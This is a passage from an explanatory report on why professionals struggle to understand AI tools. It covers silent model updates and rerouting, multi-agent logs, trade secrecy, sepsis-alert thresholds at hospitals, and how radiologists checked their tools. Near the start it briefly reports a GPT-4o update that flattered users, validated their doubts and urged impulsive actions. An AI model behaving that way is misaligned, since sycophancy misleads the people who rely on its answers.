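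Anthropic's explanation confirmed that the product had got worse, but the company denied ever degrading its models intentionally. Nolan reports that some users still suspected the company was saving computing power. The logs support noxa's belief that something had changed, but they are much weaker evidence of why. Only Anthropic has the records that could establish the reason.

### Updates, faults and substitutions

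A supplier can change a model without changing its name. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was overly agreeable. Its responses validated users' doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On the night of Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A regular user could have encountered three different configurations under the name GPT-4o in less than a week.

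OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. A lawyer who mentioned her client's preferred outcome that weekend would have been more likely to get agreement from the model, and might well have mistaken it for confirmation. OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

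Faults in the servers are harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. One programmer could therefore have kept getting worse answers while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. The share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% when the model was used through Amazon and stayed below 0.0004% through Google.

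A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which users could at least recognise as a fault. The third sometimes prevented the model from choosing the most probable next token. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, so users had little reason to suspect more than an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovered from isolated errors. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. These rules protect a law firm's confidential questions, but they also make it harder for the supplier to diagnose wrong answers.

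A product may also substitute one model for another. According to the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a programmer using OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 noticed that it had become slower and felt different by the afternoon. Detailed logs showed that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the likely cause. Automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious security work and send risky requests to the less capable model. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic and was still refining its notices to users. By the end of April, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), the product displayed a notice when it switched models, but legitimate programming work often triggered the classifier.

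Suppliers may also reroute requests to keep a service running. On July 20, 2026, errors at the company supplying GPT-5.3-Codex disrupted use of the model through GitHub's Copilot assistant, which offers models from several companies. GitHub (2026) announced on its status page that it was automatically rerouting traffic, but did not say where. Programmers could not tell from this notice whether their requests were going to the same model on another server or to a different model.

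### Several agents

Some products divide a task among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. For the lawyer's question, one agent might search for judgments, a second summarise them and a third write the advice. Suppose a judgment allows the restriction only if the employer pays for it, and the summary leaves out that condition. The third agent hasn't received the judgment, so it can't detect the omission, and its advice may be wrong even if it follows from the summary.

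For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built such systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer. The interviewees meant quite different things by "transparency".

Several participants wanted to see the internal workings so that they could find errors. One wanted to know at all times what each agent was working on and what information it had, because mistakes could arise there. Another wanted an audit log of what information an agent had fetched, why it had chosen a tool, and what the agents had passed to one another. In the lawyer's case, such a log would reveal the faulty summary. The participant who wanted the log also said that developers usually think about transparency only after something has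 gone wrong.

Others were thinking of people who would never read a log. They wanted each product to come with a clear statement of what it could not do, or to display the agents' exchanges as a group chat or flow diagram. One participant thought users would first demand proof that the system worked. Some took transparency to mean publishing the code so that other people could reproduce the results, while others took it to mean documentation for auditors or measurements of bias in the output.

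These aims can conflict. Naik and colleagues note that the detail developers need may overwhelm users, while a summary simple enough for users may leave out what an auditor needs. The "catch-22" of the title came from a participant who thought transparency was crucial for long-term trust, but that companies would not ask for it until the system had proved useful. By then, companies may already depend on a product that keeps poor records.

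The interview participants all worked for one company and had far more access and technical knowledge than most lawyers or doctors, so the interviews can't show what those professionals would want. They do show that a hospital asking a supplier for "transparency" should specify whether it means a log, a list of limitations or test results.

### Trade secrets, gaming and security

Some of this opacity is the deliberate secrecy that Burrell described. Suppliers may withhold a model's internals, its data and its prompts, as Abiri notes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026).

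One justification for withholding information is trade secrecy. A competitor could copy a carefully tested system prompt in seconds. Some users in the Hacker News discussion suspected that Anthropic hid the model's full reasoning to stop competitors from training models on it, although the reasons bcherny gave were speed and users' lack of interest. A second justification is the risk of gaming, since people who know the criteria may change their behaviour to get a result they don't deserve. A third is security. If OpenAI published exactly what triggers its classifiers, attackers could rephrase their requests to avoid detection.

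In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg accept that trade secrecy and gaming can be real concerns but argue that they justify much less secrecy than companies and public agencies claim. They set four conditions for harmful gaming. The tool must use loose stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know. People must be able to change the characteristics it uses, and to do so easily enough. The change must also improve their result without making them more deserving of it. Suppose a lender's model favours applicants with a landline. An applicant could install one cheaply without becoming likelier to repay, so publishing this criterion would invite gaming. Nobody can change their age, however, so the lender could disclose how age affects the score without that risk.

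The same test applies to professionals who enter the data. Allegheny County told its call screeners little about their tool because it feared they would adjust their entries. But a screener can't change how many earlier reports the county has on file. The county could have disclosed the weight of that input and withheld only the weights of inputs that depended on what the screener typed.

On this account, trade secrecy is useful only as far as it encourages innovation. That justification for secrecy is weak when a public agency pays a company to build a custom tool, since the contract already covers the cost of development. Secrecy can also harm the market, because buyers often can't tell how good a decision tool is even after using it, so a company may earn little from improving it.

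Cofone and Strandburg also argue that developers can disclose a great deal about a model even if nobody fully understands it. They can report how often it makes each kind of error and for which groups of people, where the training data came from, what the model was designed to predict, how they tested it, and how they will monitor it after release. The radiologist could learn from such a list that her tool misses more tumours in women under 50, say, without seeing the model's weights. If publishing the details would be risky, developers could give them to an independent auditor or a government agency. Cofone and Strandburg accept full secrecy towards the public in some cases, for example when a moderately accurate tool is easy to game and a better one would be too difficult or expensive to build.

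This argument is convincing for tools that make one kind of prediction. It is harder to apply to a general language model, because the model's error rate on employment law may differ greatly from its error rate on tax, and a new line in the system prompt can change both. The article calls for equivalent measures for such systems, but someone would have to choose the tasks and repeat the tests after each significant change.

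### The suppliers' reply

Suppliers can fairly reply that more disclosure would not have helped much in several of these cases. Anthropic had the full system prompt and weeks of internal tests but did not expect the length limit to do harm, and a lawyer reading the same line would hardly have predicted it better. Most users kept the lower reasoning setting despite repeated notices. Suppliers also publish more than many users read. In late 2026, Anthropic's public change log for Claude Code (2026) even recorded which typefaces the product's design guidance now recommended. A user trying to learn why an answer got worse may struggle to find the relevant entry among hundreds like that.

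This is a good argument against publishing everything, but it doesn't justify withholding the few facts a user needs to notice a change. A supplier could label each answer with the exact model version, the reasoning setting, the system prompt's version number and a record of any rerouting. None of these would reveal the prompt's wording or a filter's rules. A record of rerouting might help an attacker a little, but OpenAI already provides one.

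With such a record, the programmer in February would have seen the name of the substituted model immediately. The record would have distinguished the agreeable GPT-4o from the version before it, and shown that Claude Code's instructions changed on April 16. It would not have exposed the bug that removed probable tokens, which Anthropic had not yet found. It also would not have shown whether a new version was better or worse. But a user who knows the date of a change can compare answers from before and after it, and an employer with thousands of logged answers could do so reliably.

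### What users ask for and what they get

Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, asked a panel at Geneva University Hospitals what its members wanted to know about AI in medicine. The panel initially had 31 members, including 11 health professionals, 4 software developers, 4 patient partners and 3 medical students. Between 20 and 29 people attended each of six one-hour workshops.

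In the second workshop, participants sorted possible requirements, which the researchers call indicators, into essential, useful and accessory. In the third and fourth, they rated, from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need on each indicator before accepting five uses of AI: triage, diagnosis, treatment advice, a public chatbot and a tool that summarises documents for clinicians. The researchers added the last two indicators later, so those two have no such ratings.

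| Indicator | Rated essential | Average minimum transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of a decision | 84% | 8.24 |
| The model's level of confidence | 68% | 8.66 |
| Explanation of the determining factors | 68% | 8.56 |
| Documentation of training data | 68% | 7.63 |
| Notice that AI is in use | 60% | 8.20 |
| Explanations adapted to the audience | 60% | 7.35 |
| Access to a human contact | 56% | 7.40 |
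| Independent oversight, such as audits | 52% | 7.61 |
| Clear description of the human's role | 48% | 8.05 |
| Public governance | 44% | 7.04 |
| Accessible transparency indicators | 44% | 7.63 |
| Traceable audit logs | 40% | 7.77 |
| Concrete examples and limits | 32% | 8.07 |
| Reports on performance and bias | 32% | 8.10 |
| How the model works in general | 24% | 7.06 |
| Documentation of effects on society | 12% | 6.21 |
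| Environmental impact of training | 4% | 3.86 |
| Environmental impact of use | 4% | 4.14 |
| Data confidentiality and security | – | – |
| Patient information and consent | – | – |

The most popular item was human review, meaning that a person could reconsider the result, which isn't information about the model. Relatively few participants thought it essential to know how the model works in general. Participants wanted more transparency as the AI came closer to deciding treatment, with average ratings rising from 6.54 for the chatbot to 7.71 for treatment advice. A 20-minute briefing on what explanation methods can and can't do hardly changed the ratings.

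The order of the other items depends on how the researchers asked. Only 32% called performance and bias reports essential, compared with 68% for training data documentation, yet participants set a higher minimum for the performance reports. Individual ratings also varied widely, and fewer than half of the panel were health professionals, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of what clinicians want. Surprisingly, none of the 20 indicators specifically covers notice of a supplier's changes to the system, though an audit log might record them. Perhaps people don't think to ask about changes until one has affected them.

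Professional users want more information about training data than suppliers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford University, scores the makers of large AI models out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in the previous edition to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect new companies and revised questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about training data and about how people used their models after release. The index covers only public disclosures, and a hospital may obtain more through its contract.

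The law entitles some professional users to more information. Under the European Union's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must give the organisation that uses it instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The organisation must assign competent people to oversee the system, and must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. These duties cover many medical devices, but generally not a lawyer's research assistant or a programmer's coding tool. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Since August 2025, the makers of general-purpose models have had to give technical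 documentation to companies that build products on those models, but not to the professionals who use the products.

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the radiologist's tool is still regulated as a device. A federal rule finalised in 2023 required certified health-record systems to give users access to 31 items of information about the predictive tools their developers supplied, including details of training data and testing. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing that requirement.

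Even where such documents exist, they describe a tool as the supplier tested it, but the hospital may choose a different threshold before radiologists start using it.

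## How local settings and data change what an output means

Suppose a supplier reports that its tool raises an alert for 80% of patients who have a certain condition (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of patients who don't (its specificity). A nurse sees the words "high risk" beside a patient's name and wants to know how likely the patient is to have the condition. She can't work this out from the supplier's figures alone, because it also depends on how common the condition is among her hospital's patients. If the hospital has changed the threshold for raising an alert, the supplier's figures no longer apply.

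### Thresholds and prevalence

If 2% of 10,000 patients have the condition, the tool correctly raises an alert for 160 of the 200 who have it (80%) and falsely raises one for 980 of the 9,800 who don't (10%). Staff therefore get 1,140 alerts, of which 14% are correct.

The hospital might raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. Suppose sensitivity then falls to 50% and specificity rises to 98%. The tool finds 100 of the 200 patients with the condition and raises 196 false alerts, so 34% of its 296 alerts are right. Another hospital might keep the original threshold but treat sicker patients, 10% of whom have the condition. Its staff would get 800 correct alerts and 900 false ones, so 47% of the alerts would be right.

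| Setting | Alerts | Alerts that are right | Patients missed | Risk for a patient with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% have the condition, lower threshold | 1,140 | 14% | 40 | 0.5% |
| 2% have the condition, higher threshold | 296 | 34% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 10% have the condition, lower threshold | 1,700 | 47% | 200 | 2.4% |

A nurse who is told only "high risk" can't tell these situations apart. Understanding the model's internals wouldn't help her, since the model is the same in every row. The radiologist would have the same problem if she moved from a screening clinic, where few patients have cancer, to a cancer hospital. The tool might circle an identical spot for the same reason, but the spot would be much more likely to be cancer.

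Choosing a threshold also involves a value judgment. In the hospital where 2% of patients have the condition, the lower threshold finds 60 more of them than the higher one but also produces 784 more false alerts, about 13 for each extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a missed case is, what a false alarm leads to and how much time the staff have. If nobody recorded the reasons for the threshold, the nurse can't tell whether the hospital meant an alert as a reason to start treatment or only to take another look.

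### The Epic sepsis model

Sensitivity and specificity often change when a tool moves to a new hospital, although the example assumes they stay the same. They changed for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a penalised logistic regression, the same simple type of model as the child-welfare scores in Colorado, but Epic kept it proprietary.

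*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reports how University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

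Much of the gap came from how each group defined the ground truth. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

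The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could see the score rise and mistake the rise for independent confirmation of her suspicion. In an earlier study, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

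Michigan's results did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version. Dutta and colleagues also mention a study of a hospital where the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after it introduced alerts based on the model. They consider the study prone to bias, partly because staff who look harder for sepsis will find more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve.

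In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees. Hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. A nurse who looks up "the Epic sepsis model" therefore needs to know which version her hospital has.

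To compare the four systems, the researchers chose a threshold for each at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
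| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

With these thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. Differences in prevalence don't explain the last column. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as in Michigan, which would alone make MetroHealth's alerts less reliable. They were more reliable because the model raised far fewer false alarms there. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches the hospital than sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay. A hospital therefore can't work out what its alerts mean by combining its own sepsis rate with another hospital's sensitivity and specificity.

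The four systems weren't strictly using the same model, because each had adjusted it to its own past patients. But staff at all four would have seen the same product name and the same scale from 0 to 100.

How often an alert is right also depends on what one counts. In the table, each visit counts once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When the researchers instead counted every score above the threshold, sepsis followed within four hours only 2% to 4% of the time. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for several hours, which spares staff many interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

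### Data fields, delays and the screen

Before a hospital can use a model like this, its staff have to match each input to a field in their own records. Dutta and colleagues describe this work at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Epic specified the inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, medication and nurses' assessments, and the local team matched them to the group's data. If the record didn't say how a patient was receiving oxygen, the team entered "room air", meaning no extra oxygen.

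When no oxygen use is recorded, the model assumes the patient is breathing room air, which is reasonable for most patients. But if a nurse starts a patient on oxygen and has no time to record it, this assumption could make the score too low. A doctor looking at the score couldn't tell, though she could correct for it immediately if the screen displayed "oxygen: room air (assumed)".

Late data cause similar problems. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. About 10% of sepsis patients at Emory and 30% in Michigan met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and analyse blood. If there is no alert for a new patient, the risk may therefore be low or the laboratory may simply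 not have finished, and staff can't tell which unless the screen shows it.

The scale can also mislead users. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. At every threshold the researchers set, at most half of the flagged patients had sepsis, so even a very high score didn't make sepsis more likely than not. The caseworkers in Colorado had a similar difficulty with a risk score from 1 to 20.

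Whether a patient counts as having had sepsis also depends on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis was present in 2.9% of visits under the definition most common in research, 2.0% under the one for public health surveillance, and 1.2% under the one for hospital quality reports. At thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11.4%, 5.9% and 6.8% of flagged visits, respectively, involved sepsis. A committee concerned with quality reports and a doctor concerned with a patient could therefore reasonably disagree about how good the alerts were.

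The best threshold also varied within the hospitals. It was 9 for all visits together but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. If a hospital uses one threshold throughout, the same alert will mean different things on different wards.

Hospitals also decide how much of a tool's output the staff see. They may show a coloured flag instead of the score, or leave out explanations, as one hospital did with the saliency maps from its bone-age tool. A more useful display might add a line such as "At this hospital, about 1 in 8 patients with this alert has sepsis", with the name of whoever set the threshold and the date. The figure would need regular checking, because a change in the patients or a supplier update could make it wrong.

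Finding the person responsible may take some effort. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI made more than one group or person accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. The most common were a special committee (66%) and department heads (60%). Several reviewers may catch more problems than one, but a night-shift nurse could have trouble finding out which of them knows why the threshold is 14.

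### How many hospitals test models on their own patients

Chang and colleagues used a national survey of hospitals, which the American Hospital Association conducts with funding from the US health department. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records. Among these hospitals, the share that had evaluated all or most of their models rose between 2023 and 2024:

| Evaluation of all or most models | 2023 | 2024 | "Don't know" in 2024 |
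|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | not asked | 58% | 18% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which draws on the same survey, explains that the questions were about tests on data from the hospital or its wider health system. A system-wide test could hide differences between the system's members as large as those between Michigan and MetroHealth.

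The survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically its chief information officer. Very few hospitals reported testing none of their models for accuracy, so most of those that didn't report any testing answered "don't know." If the person who answered the survey doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, a nurse probably won't either.

These figures probably give too favourable a picture. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers weighted the results for differences such as size, but hospitals that test their models may still have been more willing to answer. A hospital could also count a brief check of a few records as an evaluation. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and larger hospitals and members of health systems were more likely to report local testing.

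Hospitals also have more testing to do. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI, mostly to write notes from recordings of appointments. That was more than double the figure for 2024. These tools have no single threshold or false-alarm rate, so a hospital can't test them the way it tests a sepsis model. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their records supplier, 68% from other companies and 55% from their own staff. A clinician may therefore work with several tools that different people configured and tested.

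### Silent testing and feedback logs

In a silent test, a hospital runs a model on its current patients and stores the results without showing them to staff. Researchers later compare the results with what happened to the patients. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model this way for more than five months before Mass General Brigham considered using it.

A silent test is more realistic than a test on cleaned-up historical records because the model runs on the hospital's actual data, with its gaps and delays. It also prevents the alerts from affecting the outcome that researchers use to judge them. The definition of sepsis most common in research counts a patient only if clinicians order a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and give antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues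 studied alerts that staff could see, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They think a large effect is unlikely because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version came into use.

A silent test, in which staff don't see the alerts, can't show how they will respond to them. Nurses who get seven false alarms for every correct alert may start to ignore them all, and the hospital will find this out only when the alerts go live.

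In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) describe software that they built for running imaging models and installed at six hospitals in Canada. Each model must pass a silent test before clinicians see its results, and needs a label stating its purpose, suitable patients, accuracy and known failures. One model looks for weak pumping by the right side of the heart. Its positive results are correct 28% of the time and its negative results 96% of the time. A cardiologist could not learn from a single result that the model is therefore better for ruling the problem out than for confirming it.

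The software records each result with its inputs, time and model version. The same model version could still give different outputs, because different versions of PyTorch, a common programming library, processed images differently. The team now supplies ten test examinations with each model so a hospital can check that it reproduces the original results.

Nearly all the figures on daily use come from one site, the Montreal Heart Institute, because four of the six hospitals mainly use the software to analyse old images. In June and July 2026, the software started 607 analyses of heart X-ray films there, and 92 failed, all because the study contained no suitable images. Whenever a model doesn't run, the reason appears in the staff's worklist, so a doctor won't mistake a missing result for a normal one.

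Clinicians can also rate each result, and must choose a reason for a negative rating. Over 13 weeks they gave 638 ratings, 78% of them positive. The 140 negative ratings included 41 for missed findings, 33 for disputed measurements and 19 for using the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. These last 19 are especially useful to a hospital, because the cause may be how images reach the model, which its own staff can fix.

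The 78% doesn't measure accuracy, partly because the ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports. Kadoury and colleagues note that clinicians look more often at results that are flagged or that conflict with other evidence. Clinicians also can't mark a report down for missing a finding that they missed too. The labels also need checking, since one named the wrong type of image.

### Limiting a model without understanding it

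An organisation can also restrict a model so that its opacity does less harm. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) examines how the Danish Business Authority did this. The agency keeps Denmark's register of about 809,000 companies and checks for mistakes and fraud in their registrations and accounts. Its data scientists developed the models with caseworkers, the officials who make decisions about individual companies.

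"Envelopment" comes from robotics, where a factory robot's work envelope is the space its arm can reach. Factories mark this space on the floor and keep people out of it, so that the robot doesn't need to recognise a person in its way. Asatiani and colleagues found that the agency similarly restricted its models by controlling what they worked on, what they learned from and what effect their outputs had.

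One model checked whether documents were signed. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the picture as a signed document. The data scientists didn't need to find out why. They added a filter that accepts only photographs or scans of documents, so such pictures no longer reach the model. Another tool, which read passports, often failed on badly angled photographs, so the team rotated the images.

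The agency also decided against models that keep learning from new data. Its models change only when data scientists and caseworkers retrain them together. This takes time, but staff know that a model has not changed between retrainings. One caseworker said that training a model and seeing its output had greatly improved his understanding of it.

For some models, the data scientists suggested a threshold, which caseworkers could raise or lower. Caseworkers could also "mute" a model whose results weren't useful to them, and the data scientists would then retrain it. A caseworker always checked a model's suggestion before the agency made a decision that affected a company.

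With the signature model, a caseworker can fully explain a rejection without knowing how the neural network reached the same conclusion. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, she can answer, "I have looked at the document. It is not signed." The data scientists felt free to use an opaque model for this task because a person could easily check the result.

Asatiani and colleagues advise organisations to look hard for a readable model before turning to envelopment, and warn against treating envelopment as a substitute for one. Their study relies on interviews, observation and documents from a single public agency, which also provided half of one researcher's funding. It describes the restrictions in detail but can't show how many errors they prevented.

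### What remains hidden from the caseworker

A model's signature check is unusually easy to verify, because the caseworker can see the right answer on the page. The agency also worked on a model for predicting bankruptcy. If such a model flags a company that looks healthy, the caseworker can read its accounts, but they don't show whether it will go bankrupt, which may not be known for a year or more. She might want to know whether the model reacted to falling sales, a late filing or a mistyped figure. Filters and controlled retraining make some bad reasons less likely, but they don't show why the model flagged this company.

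She may also not know exactly what a model is meant to find. One caseworker said that his team wanted models to point out suspicious areas nobody had thought of, while other departments wanted to find cases just like one they had already caught. He said, for example, that a past wave of fraud among bakeries was no longer a reason to look for bakeries. A model trained on old cases could keep flagging bakeries, and the word "suspicious" on the screen would not show her whether the pattern was new or outdated.

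Letting users change thresholds can also mislead their colleagues. If a caseworker raises a shared threshold during a busy month and the system doesn't display the change, a colleague who later sees no alert for a company may take that as a good sign. Two people in the same office would then be in the same position as nurses at hospitals with different thresholds.

A caseworker who checks only the documents a model marks "unsigned" will catch its false alarms but miss the unsigned documents it accepted. To find those, someone has to examine a random sample of the accepted documents. If the model accepts 10,000 documents and 1% of them are actually unsigned (invented numbers), a sample of 300 would contain about three mistakes. The check is simple, but a manager has to give someone time to do it.

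## How the organisation of work creates or reduces opacity

A professional whose AI tool contradicts her can look at the evidence again or ask someone who knows the tool better. Whether she does either depends partly on her employer, which decides how long she has for each case and whose job it is to question the output. Lebovitz and colleagues found large differences even within one hospital when they compared three groups of radiologists whose tools did not explain their results.

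### Three departments in one hospital

The researchers began ten months of fieldwork in January 2019 at a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their thinking aloud because they were teaching students and junior doctors as they worked.

One department looked for lung cancer and another for breast cancer. The third estimated children's bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to treat a child who is growing slowly. Each used a neural-network tool that had done well in published tests. The radiologists made their own judgment before looking at the tool's result. Their judgment differed from the result in most of the cases the researchers observed, and radiologists in all three departments were frustrated that they couldn't tell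 why.

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the tool's results in their final diagnoses. All three departments welcomed new technology, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, so neither enthusiasm for AI nor seniority seems to explain the difference.

### A lung scan, a mammogram and an X-ray of a hand

A CT scan shows the chest as a series of thin slices. A lung nodule appears as a small white circle, but a scan may contain hundreds of other white circles that are normal tissue or bone. To tell them apart, a radiologist scrolls through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule stops abruptly.

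One radiologist, Dr. T, finished his own search before opening the tool's results, which marked three places he hadn't flagged. Puzzled, he re-examined each one on the scan. He decided the tool was wrong about one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

The breast radiologists worked faster, each seeing more than 100 patients on a typical day and spending less than three minutes on a case. Their tool put a small symbol on any place it classified as malignant and gave no further information. Usually it marked places that the radiologist had already judged normal, such as old scars, and she dismissed the symbols after a glance.

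Sometimes the tool did not mark an area that had worried a radiologist. In one such case, a radiologist had called a patient back for more images. A week later, a colleague, Dr. L, opened the original mammogram and noticed that the tool had not marked the area. She studied the new images and judged it benign. If the first radiologist had given the tool's result more weight, the patient might have avoided the extra tests. But only the patient's later health could show whether the tool was right, and another radiologist said that radiologists couldn't cancel a biopsy on the basis of an AI result.

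To estimate bone age, a radiologist compares an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. Dr. D thought one boy's bone age was between 8 and 9. The AI tool's estimate was between 9 and 10, closer to 10. To find out why, she looked at the X-ray and the textbook again, saw nothing new, and kept her estimate.

In published tests, the bone-age tool had agreed with radiologists in over 95% of cases. This is consistent with the frequent disagreements at Urbanside because the tests compared verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal", not exact ages. If the normal range for this boy were 7 to 11, for example, Dr. D and the tool would both have called him normal. She therefore could not use the published figure to judge how seriously to take a difference of a year.

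### What the lung radiologists did differently

Lebovitz and colleagues call what Dr. T did an "AI interrogation practice", their term for how experts relate a tool's claim to their own knowledge. The lung radiologists zoomed in on a marked area and scrolled back and forth through the slices around it. They changed the contrast to judge its density and checked older scans to see whether it had grown. Afterwards they felt more certain of their diagnosis, even when they had overruled the tool.

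The radiologists learned from this whether the marked area was a nodule, but not how the tool had produced its result. Dr. F dismissed two marks as parts of bones that can look like nodules. That resemblance had plausibly misled the tool, but Dr. F had no way to check. Interrogation helped the radiologists settle a disagreement with the tool but left it almost as opaque as before.

The paper suggests three factors that might explain why only one department worked this way: whether the tool reduces professionals' uncertainty, how much time they have, and how rich their other evidence is.

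| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main difficulty without AI | Finding every nodule | Deciding whether an abnormality is malignant | Little difficulty |
| Main evidence | Several series of CT slices | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray and a textbook |
| Time | High pressure, but willing to spend more | Less than three minutes per patient | High pressure, with 40 to 50 other diagnoses a day |
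| Usual response to disagreement | Examine the area and often change the diagnosis | Glance at it and dismiss it | Look at the same X-ray again and keep the estimate |

The lung radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, and their tool helped by pointing to possible nodules. When a fault interrupted the service one afternoon, Dr. V messaged and then phoned a technician, put the case aside while she waited, and only reluctantly wrote her report without the tool. The breast radiologists also worried about missing something, but they found it even harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant. A symbol on the image did not help them weigh its shape, its edges and the patient's history. For the bone-age radiologists, the tool mostly created doubt about a task they had considered straightforward.

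Time mattered most in the breast department. If properly checking the tool's marks took two minutes per patient, 100 patients would add more than three hours to the radiologist's day. Doctors normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are unsure, but the tools gave one on every patient, including the easy cases. An employer that buys such a tool to save time may therefore give staff too little time to use it well.

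The third factor is the most convincing. Dr. T could look at a marked spot from several angles, in thicker or thinner slices and at different contrasts, so he had a good chance of seeing something he had missed. Dr. D had only one flat image, which she had already studied.

### The missing saliency maps

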